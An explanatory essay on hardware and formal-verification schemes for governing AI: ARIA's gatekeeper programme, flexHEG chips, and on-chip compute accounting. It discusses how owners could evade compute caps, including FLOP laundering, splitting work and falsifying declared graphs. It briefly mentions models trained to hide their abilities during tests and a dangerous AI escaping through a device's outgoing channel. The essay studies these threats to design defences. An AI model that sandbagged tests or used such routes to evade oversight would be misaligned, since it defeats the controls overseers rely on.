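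The paper recommends Tegmark and Omohundro's geofenced, time-limited and throttled hardware as an early application. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected verified ordinary code to replace neural networks in powerful deployed systems, but the paper treats this as one complementary option. The terms "provable contract" and "proof-carrying code" do not appear in the body of the paper.

The example closest to proof-gated compute is an AI that manages a data centre. It allocates computing time among customers, and its specification requires it to respect their contracts, legal caps on computation and security rules. The world model includes cryptographically secured hardware that keeps the customers' programs apart. The guarantee covers the managing AI, and customers' programs do not need proofs of their own. The example does not cover how the AI would recognise a program that breaks a cap by splitting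 its work among several accounts.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote mostly about proofs of compliance. In 2024, a limit on probability became a standard form of the guarantee. The object of the proof also changed, from each program a chip might run to the behaviour of one deployed AI system in a modelled setting.

This makes the proposal easier to combine with existing AI. Developers can train a neural network on ordinary accelerators and seek a guarantee before letting it act, which avoids the training problem that McCluskey raised. But ordinary accelerators don't prevent someone else from running a dangerous AI without a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them globally, and leave most of the problem of global adoption to others.

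"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues less strongly that its approach is the only path. It allows that other frameworks might provide quantitative guarantees, and recommends a portfolio of methods, including some that need fewer resources and give weaker assurance.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, began the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to build such a system, with Dalrymple as its director. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, calls the central idea a "gatekeeper", an AI-based safeguard that lets another AI operate only within an agreed specification.

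In the basic version, the gatekeeper acts before deployment. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. Another AI trains a controller that should be easy to verify, and yet another searches for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below the chosen limit. A formally verified proof checker examines the resulting certificate. If the certificate passes, the operator may deploy the controller. Dalrymple listed supermartingales, which are scores like the one in the power-line example, among the possible kinds of certificate. ARIA's list of funded *Safeguarded AI* projects includes a project on them at the University of Birmingham.

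The specification can also measure harm against a baseline in which the AI does nothing. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed under that baseline must be below 10⁻⁴. Without the baseline, the limit would also count accidents that would have happened anyway.

Proving one controller safe in every situation may be too difficult, so Dalrymple also described a version that checks each action as it comes up. It needs a second, simpler controller whose only job is to bring the system back to a safe state. On the electricity grid, the process would run as follows:

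1. The main AI proposes an action, such as sending more power over a line for the next five minutes.
2. The verifier tries to certify that, after this action, the backup controller would still very likely be able to stabilise the grid.
3. If it succeeds in time, the action goes ahead, and the process starts again with the next proposal.
4. If it fails or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over. The previous check has already certified that it can recover from the current state.

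The safety argument is an induction, like the loop invariant in the matrix example. The grid starts in a state from which the backup can recover, and every approved action leads to another such state. A slow verifier makes the grid somewhat less efficient, because the backup takes over more often, but not less safe. The backup is essential because an operator cannot switch off the control of a power grid, whereas Necula and Lee's kernel could reject a packet filter and carry on without it.

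Electricity is a promising test because operators already understand the physics and have controllers for comparison. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, system operators have not adopted one kind of AI for coordinating energy resources at the edge of the grid because it lacks safety guarantees. In their SAGEflex project for the programme, the Oxford researchers planned test problems of increasing size and a software platform that could later use ARIA's gatekeeper. Their team was one of nine in a first round of applications work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

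### How ARIA changed the programme

Dalrymple's ambitions for the gatekeeper went beyond electricity. He hoped for a worldwide consensus that developers should use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until such systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, competing players would have reason to cooperate if reaching that point took less than 15 years and the restricted AI produced more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Rival parties might use the programme's open-source software to check certificates from each other's AI systems. The 2025 flexHEG reports, which ARIA also commissioned, had a similar purpose.

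For the machine-learning work, ARIA (2025) offered £18 million to one organisation, with applications due on 1 October. It then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have found no suitable winner.

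ARIA later dropped the second round of applications in physical systems such as power grids, but let the first-round projects finish. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface. The plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. That conclusion is a bigger problem for the gatekeeper than the dropped round, because a gatekeeper does little to constrain people who can use an equally capable AI without one.

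Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, succeeded him as programme director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 rewrite of the founding document, says the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient to AI. It moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents produce formal models, specifications and proofs, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. The programme is due to end in 2027.

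ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to securing the code on Android devices. In September 2026, it opened a further call for software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, a separate team will attack each verified component to find weaknesses. HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

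Much of this work proves properties of software, so it is closer to Necula and Lee's original scheme than to a limit on an AI's effects in the world. It could also help the hardware proposals, since Ammann lists processors and firmware among the possible applications. She still describes a main controller with a monitor and a verified backup as a design for later physical applications. But ARIA cancelled the planned second round before it could show whether a gatekeeper can control a large physical system at a competitive cost, and this is still unknown.

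Ammann expects AI to take over more of the search for proofs, which would leave people to scrutinise the specifications and assumptions the proofs depend on. She also lists as an open question how reliable and steerable the AI systems that help with this work will remain. A proof checker can detect an invalid proof from an untrustworthy AI, but it can't detect that a specification the same AI helped to write leaves out an important danger.

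## The original idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and why its authors revised it

A gatekeeper constrains only the AI systems that someone has put behind it. Dalrymple proposed constraining everyone else through the chips that frontier AI depends on, using flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). He originally envisioned that each powerful AI chip would enforce a public set of rules by itself. Several governments would agree on the rules and could update them, and nobody could escape them by exploiting a software bug or opening the chip.

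Petrie and colleagues describe the original idea in an appendix to their April 2025 overview, where they also explain why they moved away from it. The chip would not report to anyone, because if it could not break the rules, no authority would need to know what it was computing, who owned it or where it was. The rules would also limit what later rules could contain, so that a future government could not order the chips to start sending reports.

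The privacy was meant to help rivals reach agreement. In their August 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues present the chip as a substitute for a "missing trusted third party", an inspector every government would let into its data centres.

### The memo's requirements and layers

A shorter memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, argues for enforcement because punishing a violation afterwards may be pointless if the violation causes a catastrophe. Every major power therefore needs to be confident that no other has the technical means to break the rules.

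Two requirements separate the proposal from other schemes for governing computing power. First, there must be no practical way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Second, decision-makers must be able to change the rules freely without new hardware, which requires a general-purpose processor that can use many kinds of information. The second requirement makes the first harder to meet, because a channel for changing the rules could also be used to remove them.

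The memo divides the design into four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Possible mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor (the memo's term is "secure processor") | Decides whether a workload complies | Analysis of the workload before it runs; rules that arrive as signed firmware |
| Compliance inputs | Supply the facts on which the decision depends | The accelerator's instructions, performance counters, a protected clock, messages from other guarantee processors and, optionally, the chip's location |
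| Tamper detection and enforcement | Disables the chip if someone tries to open it | A conductive mesh or radio sensing; nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the chip |
| Offline power | Keeps the other layers working while the chip is unplugged | Batteries; a power supply during shipping; a fail-safe for when the power runs out |

The power layer matters because an attacker could otherwise unplug a chip, wait until its sensors stopped working and then open it. One suggested fail-safe is a circuit that uses electricity to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so that cutting the power sets it off. The same circuit would destroy an honest owner's chip if the battery failed, and Petrie and colleagues include a tolerable rate of false alarms among their design constraints.

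None of this was ready in 2024. The memo rated the mechanisms between levels 2 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. The goal was at least level 7, a prototype that works in its real environment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited researchers to apply for funding to close that gap.

### Checking a workload before it starts

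In the memo's design, the accelerator receives instructions only through the guarantee processor, so a workload that fails the check never loads. This arrangement is called an interlock.

For the check, the memo proposes static analysis, examining a computation without running it. The guarantee processor would read a compute graph, a map of the workload in which each point is an operation and each line is data passing from one operation to the next. For the earlier program that multiplies two matrices 1,000 times, the graph has 1,000 points. The processor would add up the arithmetic operations at each point and find the total below the cap. It would need no loop invariant, because the graph includes every repetition as a separate point.

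This approach is simple, but it requires the whole graph to exist in advance. A program that repeats a step until the error is small enough has no fixed graph, and neither do some of the largest language models. Petrie and Aarne point out that in a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of input through only a few of its sub-networks, the data determine which ones are used. A static graph cannot describe that choice beforehand.

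A static check also covers only the graph that the owner submits, and the owner could submit a harmless one and then run something else. Petrie and colleagues would therefore have the guarantee processor monitor whether the accelerator follows the submitted graph. They also suggest an alternative that needs no graph. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed record to every result of how much computation went into it, and would block any step that took the total over the limit. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a chip could not merge two separately trained results that had used 6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

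### Voting on the rules

A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed them. If the parties are seven governments and the threshold is five, no single government can impose a rule on the others, and any three together can block a new rule.

Owners could decline to install an update that has been voted through, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop working unless it receives an update regularly, perhaps every three months. This also lets a blocking minority shut down every chip within three months, because no update can reach the threshold if three of the seven governments refuse to sign any.

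The interim report contains a partial remedy, a baseline ruleset to which any owner could return at any time. This ruleset is mainly meant to stop a majority from forcing ever more intrusive rules on owners, but it would also keep chips running during a deadlock. It might limit only the size of a cluster, the group of chips that can exchange data at high speed. Chips in a small cluster could run anything but would communicate with the outside world only slowly.

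This depends heavily on the slow connection. A hundred H100s, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would need 16 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A thousand such clusters would need six days if they could share the work perfectly. Petrie and colleagues conceded that some systems come close to this. Developers can train the parts of a mixture-of-experts system with little communication between them, and a guarantee processor has no straightforward way to detect that its network is part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expected smaller parts to make the system less capable, and they relied on updates to deal with new ways around the rules, but a baseline that nobody can revoke would not benefit from those updates.

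### Dalrymple's conditions for a flexHEG

In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) defined the idea using three standard properties of information security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read your data, integrity means that nobody can alter it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation.

He divided these properties between the owner and the governing authority. The owner must be assured of confidentiality and integrity, whatever firmware updates come later. The authority controls availability, so it can prevent certain computations even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner. But the authority must publish its policies and have no hidden switch for turning off somebody's chips.

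Every core function must also work without an outgoing connection. Rules could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A chip could check its location by receiving signed signals from satellites, without sending anything. Dalrymple wanted this condition for safety as well as privacy. People may want to cut a dangerous AI system off from the outside world completely, and a security device that had to send messages would give the system a possible way out.

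He wanted updates far more often than the interim report did, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. On a three-month cycle, an owner could put off a new rule for three months. But if chips stopped whenever an update failed to arrive, a refusal by three of seven governments would also stop them within ten minutes. A vote could change the voting rules, so one government could start the system and others could join later without replacing any hardware. Updates could permanently narrow the range of future policies. The system also had to work at low cost in clusters of any size, with signatures that a quantum computer could not forge.

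One use he imagined was a market in permits for advanced AI agents, modelled on the medallions that some cities require for taxis. If there were 50,000 permits, people could trade them, but no more than 50,000 agents could run. Tegmark and Omohundro's throttled AI uses similar tokens, but a regulator issues them. Another use was benefit sharing. The chips could block a powerful new model from running until its developer had shared it, in encrypted form, with every party to an agreement. The recipients could run the model but not retrain it, and the developer could not take it back.

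Dalrymple argued that such a chip is feasible by breaking the design into six smaller problems, which he acknowledged were not all solved:

- a physical barrier with sensors for every kind of intrusion, which also generates electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise to mask leaks
- a way for the chip to disable itself, for example with fuses buried among the circuits that generate its memory keys
- a separate processor to apply the policies
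- a block on any code that this processor has not approved
- a channel for signed updates
- encrypted links through which the processors in a cluster can check a computation that none of them sees whole

He argues from physics that engineers should be able to list and block every route by which information could escape, because a closed surface can surround any device and signals weaken with distance. This argument doesn't show how to build the barrier, which must also let out several hundred watts of heat and let in fast data connections. The tamper-proof modules on sale in 2024 did not have to handle heat and data on that scale.

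### HACMS and the place of formal proof

Dalrymple was much more confident about software. The American military programme HACMS had produced verified software that withstood attacks on a helicopter. He said the programme had shown between 2013 and 2017 that programmers can write systems "completely free of exploitable bugs". He argued that in software, the best possible defence beats the best possible attack.

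The attacks on HACMS are good evidence that verified software is much harder to break, but they were tests, so Tegmark and Omohundro's objection to testing applies. Only the proofs could justify "completely free", and the shared-cache attack that Omohundro cited in 2013 could succeed even against a program that met its specification. Dalrymple himself excluded electromagnetic attacks and supply-chain tampering from the claim.

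Much of the work also remained to be done. His example was adding Nvidia's drivers, the software that controls its accelerators, to the verified seL4 kernel and then verifying them. This would take a lot of labour, though he thought AI could already do some of it. The proof would need an exact description of the accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne note that manufacturers generally keep their designs secret.

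In the original flexHEG, formal proof applies mainly to the checking software. The guarantee processor itself determines whether a workload complies, and neither the memo nor the interim report requires the workload's owner to supply a proof. Petrie and colleagues mention formal verification only as a way to help find flaws in the processor and its defences, along with trial attacks and rewards for reporting bugs.

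A flexHEG that enforces rules by itself reverses Necula's division of labour, in which the supplier did the hard part. Whoever writes the rules must also write software that can judge any workload anyone might submit. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues observed that when a chip only verifies claims, its operator can help by arranging the work so that compliance is easy to show. Automatic enforcement, they noted, would require the regulator to anticipate every future workload.

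### The reasons for the revision

By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded in an overview that key parts of the original vision were probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least in the first versions of the technology. Dalrymple is one of the overview's four authors, and a footnote credits him with the original concept.

Their first reason is that nobody can observe malicious intent on a chip. As with the matrix program, the same computation can serve good or bad purposes. For example, someone may search a computer system for weaknesses in order to repair them or to exploit them.

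Many safety properties also lack a definition precise enough for a chip to check automatically when an opponent is trying to fool it. Tests are an imperfect substitute because a developer might train a model to hide its abilities while being tested. The overview describes this problem as very difficult and unsolved. Petrie and colleagues wrote that these properties cannot be defined well enough "at least initially", so progress in AI safety research could weaken this objection.

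Both problems undermine the promise of privacy. If the chip cannot determine whether a use is acceptable, people have to judge it, and for that they need information about what the chip has been doing.

Another obstacle was trust, because a chip that nobody inspects is safe only if its checking software, update mechanism and physical protection are all close to flawless. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of each, treating them as independent, would be only 73 per cent sure of all three. HACMS is relevant mainly to the software, and Dalrymple had called protection against physical attack "less clearly possible" two months earlier. Petrie and colleagues thought that only widespread use could justify so much trust. Until then, inspectors would have to visit some of the chips, and they would need a register of owners and locations to find them. The memo had presented avoiding registers and inspections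 as one of the design's main attractions, although the interim report already suggested random inspections for extra assurance.

States might also regard binding rules inside their own data centres as a violation of their sovereignty, and an agreement that imposed such rules could be less stable than one based on verification. Elsewhere in the overview, Petrie and colleagues say enforced rules have the advantage that even the most powerful state could not easily abandon them alone. A government deciding whether to join could see this as the best reason to refuse. Even so, the rules would not bind a chip-making state permanently, because it could start producing chips without the mechanism.

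### Limits on future rules

The last group of reasons concerns the limits on later rulesets. These limits are the counterpart of Tegmark and Omohundro's provable meta-contract, which controls how people may change other contracts. A flexHEG's voting system already provides part of that control by determining who can change the rules. The limits would prohibit certain changes no matter how large a majority supported them.

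To build them, engineers would need a formal language for writing rules, and definitions in that language of what counts as "adding a backdoor" or "phoning home" (reporting to an authority). They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that tests every new ruleset against these definitions and that no update can replace.

Even a simple limit is hard to define. Suppose the permanent layer forbids any rule that makes the chip transmit data. A majority could still require a new licence every month and issue licences only to owners who send in reports, so owners would have to report even though the chip transmits nothing. Banning licences would close this gap, but licensing is one of the policies the memo wanted flexHEGs to support. Whoever drafts a new ruleset could attach a proof that it respects the limits, as Necula's suppliers did for packet filters, but the proof would only show that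 the ruleset respects the limits as defined. Petrie and colleagues describe the general difficulty as finding a language broad enough for rules nobody has thought of yet and simple enough for people to reason about reliably.

The permanent firmware has to be correct from the start, which is very hard for any software. Petrie and Aarne raise the same problem about an irrevocable baseline ruleset. If someone finds a security flaw in it, nobody can fix it without the cooperation of the chips' users, including those who want to exploit it. Verifying the software makes a flawless first version more plausible.

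Petrie and colleagues add that even if engineers could build such limits, the governments with the power to set the rules might choose not to restrict themselves.

### What replaced the original vision

The April 2025 overview still requires a flexHEG to be transparent and updateable, and to perform its basic functions without reporting to anyone. Enforcement becomes one option among several. Owners can instead use the guarantee processor to produce signed claims about their workloads and decide who receives them. A government might compel them to do so, but in almost all cases the chip would not. Petrie and colleagues judged that chips that only verify, with no forced updates, would probably come closest to the spirit of the original vision. Owners might also make binding commitments by voluntarily adopting rules that they cannot remove for a fixed period.

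Limiting the chip to verification protects owners better than a rule language that nobody yet knows how to write, but it gives up the memo's central aim. The chip will still run a prohibited workload, and other governments must find out and respond afterwards. The memo called for enforcement on the chip because that response might come too late.

Dalrymple has since argued publicly for the revised version. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a later essay that Ammann and Dalrymple wrote in a personal capacity, puts verification first and describes enforcement as optional. It compares the technology to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled and so made people more willing to buy. Ammann and Dalrymple still want to remove any need to send sensitive data to third parties. Their list of components includes secure updates to the rules,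 but the essay does not return to permanent limits on what those updates may contain.

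## The 2025 reports: how a chip would check and certify its own workload

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators at once. Meta used 16,000 H100s for its largest Llama 3 model, and none of them alone could show what the whole run was doing. In their April 2025 design, Petrie and colleagues therefore attach a guarantee processor to each accelerator or small group of accelerators. Each processor monitors the work on its own accelerator or group and exchanges signed records with the others, so that together they can certify a statement about the whole run, such as how much computation it used. Petrie and Aarne describe the engineering in the second of the three reports.

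### From one accelerator to the next

Petrie and Aarne's preferred design keeps the 2024 memo's interlock, which routes everything bound for the accelerator through the guarantee processor. Besides blocking prohibited workloads, which was its purpose in the memo, the interlock can let everything through and keep a record.

An interlock doesn't require anyone to trust the accelerator's internal workings or know much about its design, but it has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the data centre. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider the network interface controller (NIC), which connects a server to the network, the most promising place for outside engineers to build an interlock. Operators can replace a NIC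 without redesigning the accelerator, and Amazon already uses its own NICs to keep its customers' programs apart.

An interlock in the NIC would miss traffic sent over NVLink, which does not pass through the NIC. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 accelerators this way. The NIC can also read the accelerators' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify the readings as they pass through other components.

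The guarantee processor can be much slower than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units (about 0.5 per cent) on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and hardware for cryptography. Its small size makes publishing its design practical, and auditors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on a vote among them.

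Data sent between devices crosses cables that an attacker could tap. To protect it, the owner declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor then looks up the public keys of its intended recipients, generates a random session key, and sends each recipient an encrypted copy. Only those recipients can read the data that follows, so the guarantee processors have a reliable map of the cluster.

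Each device can look up public keys in a local table, which lets the owner set up a cluster without telling anyone. Or it can request the keys, and permission to use them, from an outside authority, which then learns the layout of every cluster before work begins. Both versions use much the same hardware, so the choice between privacy and oversight is largely a matter of configuration.

### What encryption would cost

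Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by assuming about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate one byte. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so the share of its computing power that encryption would take is

bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

This comes to about 3 per cent for NVLink traffic at 900 gigabytes per second, about 11 per cent for memory traffic at 3,000 gigabytes per second, and about 0.5 per cent for PCIe traffic at 128 gigabytes per second. (The printed PCIe formula repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the result follows from the correct figure.) These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better.

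Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an added cost of 1 to 2 per cent normally, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and perhaps 20 per cent with support from the highest levels. The cost of encrypting PCIe traffic is well within the lowest limit, but developers would probably accept the cost of encrypting NVLink only if a regulation required it. Encrypting memory would be hard to justify, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the secure enclosure, as Petrie and colleagues propose.

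If even this takes too many resources, the devices can authenticate a random sample of the traffic. Suppose the recipient checks one block in every thousand, and an attacker can't tell which. Someone who alters 1,000 blocks has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, chance of escaping detection. For 10,000 blocks, the chance falls to about 0.005 per cent. However, sampling doesn't keep the data secret, and a small alteration will usually go undetected.

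All these schemes depend on the keys inside the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can remotely trigger the response that wipes the keys. A larger enclosure is easier to fit to existing equipment but harder to maintain. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. Technicians could not open a sealed rack for every repair, so it would need spare accelerators.

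### Four ways to add the mechanism

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of giving an accelerator some or all of these abilities.

| Route | What changes | What it can verify | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The manufacturer builds a guarantee processor into the accelerator's chip or circuit board | The widest range of claims, from signals that are hard to falsify | Any rule that the processor can check, with the best protection against removal |
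| Retrofitted hardware | Someone adds a component to an existing accelerator or replaces one, such as the NIC | Network traffic, if the component is on the data path; otherwise, readings that an attacker can falsify more easily | Limits on traffic through the component, as long as the owner cannot detach it |
| Firmware | The manufacturer reprograms processors already in the equipment | Potentially the chip's internal state, though outsiders cannot easily audit a proprietary chip | Licences and simple rules, within the limits of the existing hardware security |
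| Software | The owner runs attested software on the CPUs that manage the accelerators | What the attested software did | Nothing by itself, because the owner can run other software |

Firmware is more promising than it may seem. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small programmable processors on each GPU, and one of them has access to everything on the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia seems to have formally verified the security logic on these processors. But a rival government would have to trust Nvidia about much of this, because the surrounding design is secret.

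Two of the weaker routes can also be combined. Firmware that requires a regular licence can stop a chip but can't evaluate a complicated workload, while attested software can supply a record of what the chip did. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence until auditors had received satisfactory records from the software. This would enforce a rule without new hardware, but it depends on people to review the evidence and on an authority that can shut down the chip.

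### Logs and automatic scanning

Even with access to the data, the guarantee processor needs a way to determine whether a workload complies. Petrie and Aarne describe four methods, the simplest of which leaves the decision to human auditors. At random moments, the device records a hash of the accelerator's memory, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. In a later audit, the developer must produce memory snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that led from each snapshot to the next.

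A developer who trained an undeclared model would have to invent a plausible history that matches the fingerprints already recorded. This is a strong check, but it exposes the model to the auditors, and skilled engineers may need a long time to confirm that nobody has disguised a prohibited workload. To protect trade secrets, the developer could keep the logs locally until an incident occurs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or hand them over after a delay.

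Automatic scanning requires no cooperation from the developer. The guarantee processor examines power use, memory use and communication between accelerators, and a classifier uses these patterns to classify the workload. The processor can measure simple properties directly, such as the number of accelerators involved, but the classifier has to infer whether a developer is using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

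The classifier will sometimes fail legitimate workloads and pass prohibited ones. A developer whose legitimate workload fails may be unwilling to reveal it to correct the mistake. An opponent who doesn't mind being caught can keep adjusting a prohibited workload until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret makes evasion harder for someone who wants to remain undetected, but rival governments may refuse to install a secret classifier on their chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest running improved classifiers on old logs, so that a workload that passed this year might still fail next year. They also suggest using a language model on the device to review the records.

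*ShadowScope* (2025) describes a related way to protect GPU programs. A monitor compares signals from a running program, such as timing and performance counters, with a reference from runs known to be good. This suits a short list of approved programs, but a new program has no reference.

### Declared compute graphs

The other two methods leave more of the work to the developer. In one, the developer describes the workload as a compute graph, the map of operations and data that the 2024 memo proposed examining before a run. Petrie and Aarne add a dynamic version for programs whose sequence of operations depends on their data. The developer declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor periodically checks whether the graph so far complies.

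If a program repeats a step "until the error is small enough", as in the earlier example, the guarantee processor can count the repetitions as they occur and withhold its certificate, or stop the program, when the total reaches the limit. The theoretical results showing that no algorithm can analyse certain programs in advance do not apply, because the graph contains only what has already happened.

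The declarations might be false, so the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample of the results. In the earlier example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the result has roughly 16.8 million entries, each of which takes 8,192 operations. Checking 1,000 entries therefore takes about 8.2 million operations, or 0.006 per cent of the original work. If 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, the chance that all 1,000 checks would miss them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, but the checks would almost always miss a single wrong entry.

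This test shows that a declared operation has the declared result, but not that the accelerator did nothing else in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the declarations with power use, timing and the instructions sent to the accelerator, which would make undeclared work harder to hide. They leave open how hard it would be to deceive the guarantee processor if the network traffic is genuine but an attacker can falsify the memory readings.

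The graph also becomes very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator performs ten declared operations per second and that describing each operation takes a kilobyte. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of records per second, or more than eight million gigabytes in a hundred days. No single device could store that much, so the devices would have to share the analysis and pass on summaries.

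In the fourth method, developers can use the hardware only through an approved programming framework. The framework might leave out functions that a prohibited workload needs, such as loops whose length depends on data. It might also require developers to enter a model's dimensions before training it, which would make a limit on model size easy to check. This would avoid the false alarms of a classifier, but researchers would have to give up techniques that the framework's designers hadn't anticipated. Adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch would be easier than writing a new one, but PyTorch was not designed to resist attack.

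### Which method is closest to proof-carrying code?

Having the developer declare the compute graph in advance comes closest to Necula and Lee's scheme, because the developer does extra work to make the program easy to check and the device approves the workload before it runs.

But the developer supplies only a description of the workload, whereas Necula and Lee's supplier sent a proof that the code met the policy, so the guarantee processor must check whether the description satisfies the rule. This is easy for a limit on operations and much harder for a rule about how a model learns. Necula and Lee's kernel also ran the same code it had checked, whereas the guarantee processor has to keep checking that the accelerator is following the declared graph.

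The restricted framework resembles another branch of the earlier research, programming languages whose types rule out certain errors. If no program in such a language can break a rule, nobody needs to prove that each program follows it. Engineers would still need to show that the framework has no gaps and that developers cannot bypass it.

Petrie and Aarne recommend dynamic graphs as the main goal for ambitious research, because they would be more private than manual audits, harder to fool than classifiers and less restrictive than a framework. They estimate that creating a language for the graphs and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years. This choice moves the design away from proof, because the evidence would be measurements taken during the run.

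### Adding up the receipts

Petrie and colleagues call the devices' signed records "receipts". Suppose three groups of devices train a model together and report 4.0 × 10²⁵, 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵. The guarantee processors can combine the three receipts into a new one stating only that the model used "less than 10²⁶ FLOP". The verifier learns neither the exact total nor each group's share.

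The threshold needs to be fixed in advance to keep the total secret. Otherwise, a verifier could ask about one threshold after another and halve the range of possible totals with each answer. Twenty answers would narrow the range by a factor of about a million.

Petrie and Aarne compare automated checks of this kind to a zero-knowledge proof backed by hardware. The comparison describes well what the verifier learns, but a zero-knowledge proof rests on mathematics and doesn't require trust in the machine that produced it, whereas a verifier must trust the devices' keys and measurements to believe the receipt. In the example, the measured total is close enough to the threshold that the claim would be false if the true figure were 5.3 per cent higher.

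Adding up receipts can also count the same work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, device A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to device B, which performs another 1,000 and sends back a new result labelled as taking 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, the total becomes 5,000, although the two devices performed only 3,000.

The solution is to keep a separate entry for every device:

1. The owner switches each accelerator off and on again to erase any earlier results. The interlock then gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.
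2. The interlock counts the operations that its own accelerator performs, using performance counters, the accelerator's instructions or power readings.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its entire log, which lists each contributing device and that device's count.
4. The receiving interlock adds any devices missing from its own log. If a device appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

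In the example, B returns a log with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A has an entry of 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. Keeping the higher count is safe because a device's count never falls, so the higher count already includes the lower one.

This method counts all the work that could have influenced a result, whether or not it did. If a device runs an unrelated job before joining the training run, that job counts towards the total unless the owner restarts the device first. When the total is used to enforce an upper limit, overcounting is safer than undercounting. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the method may miss work that never leads to a message. For example, a device that tries to generate useful training examples and discards them all sends no data, so its work goes uncounted.

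The log is about 30 megabytes for a million devices, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. It would add relatively more overhead to short, frequent messages, but intermediate devices could reduce this by summarising the counts of whole groups.

### Computation disguised as data

Data from outside the cluster creates a larger loophole. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save it as a file, and load the file into a new run as "training data". The interlock would treat the file as ordinary incoming data and start counting from zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering and suggest two defences.

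An auditor could inspect a dataset, perhaps by sampling it and tracing the sources, and sign its hash if people wrote the contents. The interlock would record the hash of any data entering the cluster, and a verifier would later check whether the auditor had signed it. AI-written text is harder to certify, because it could come with a receipt only if the AI ran on devices with guarantee processors. Text from any other computer would have no record of the computation that produced it.

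The alternative is to delay outside data so that laundering takes too long to be worthwhile. An auditor or a public blockchain could confirm that a dataset's hash existed at least three months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, someone restarting from saved models would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from sharing one training run in real time.

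These delays suit a fixed dataset much better than a conversation with a user, who expects an answer at once. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of unexplained data but record how much has accumulated. This helps against the transfer of an entire model, which may take up hundreds of gigabytes, but is less effective when a short message carries the result of a long computation.

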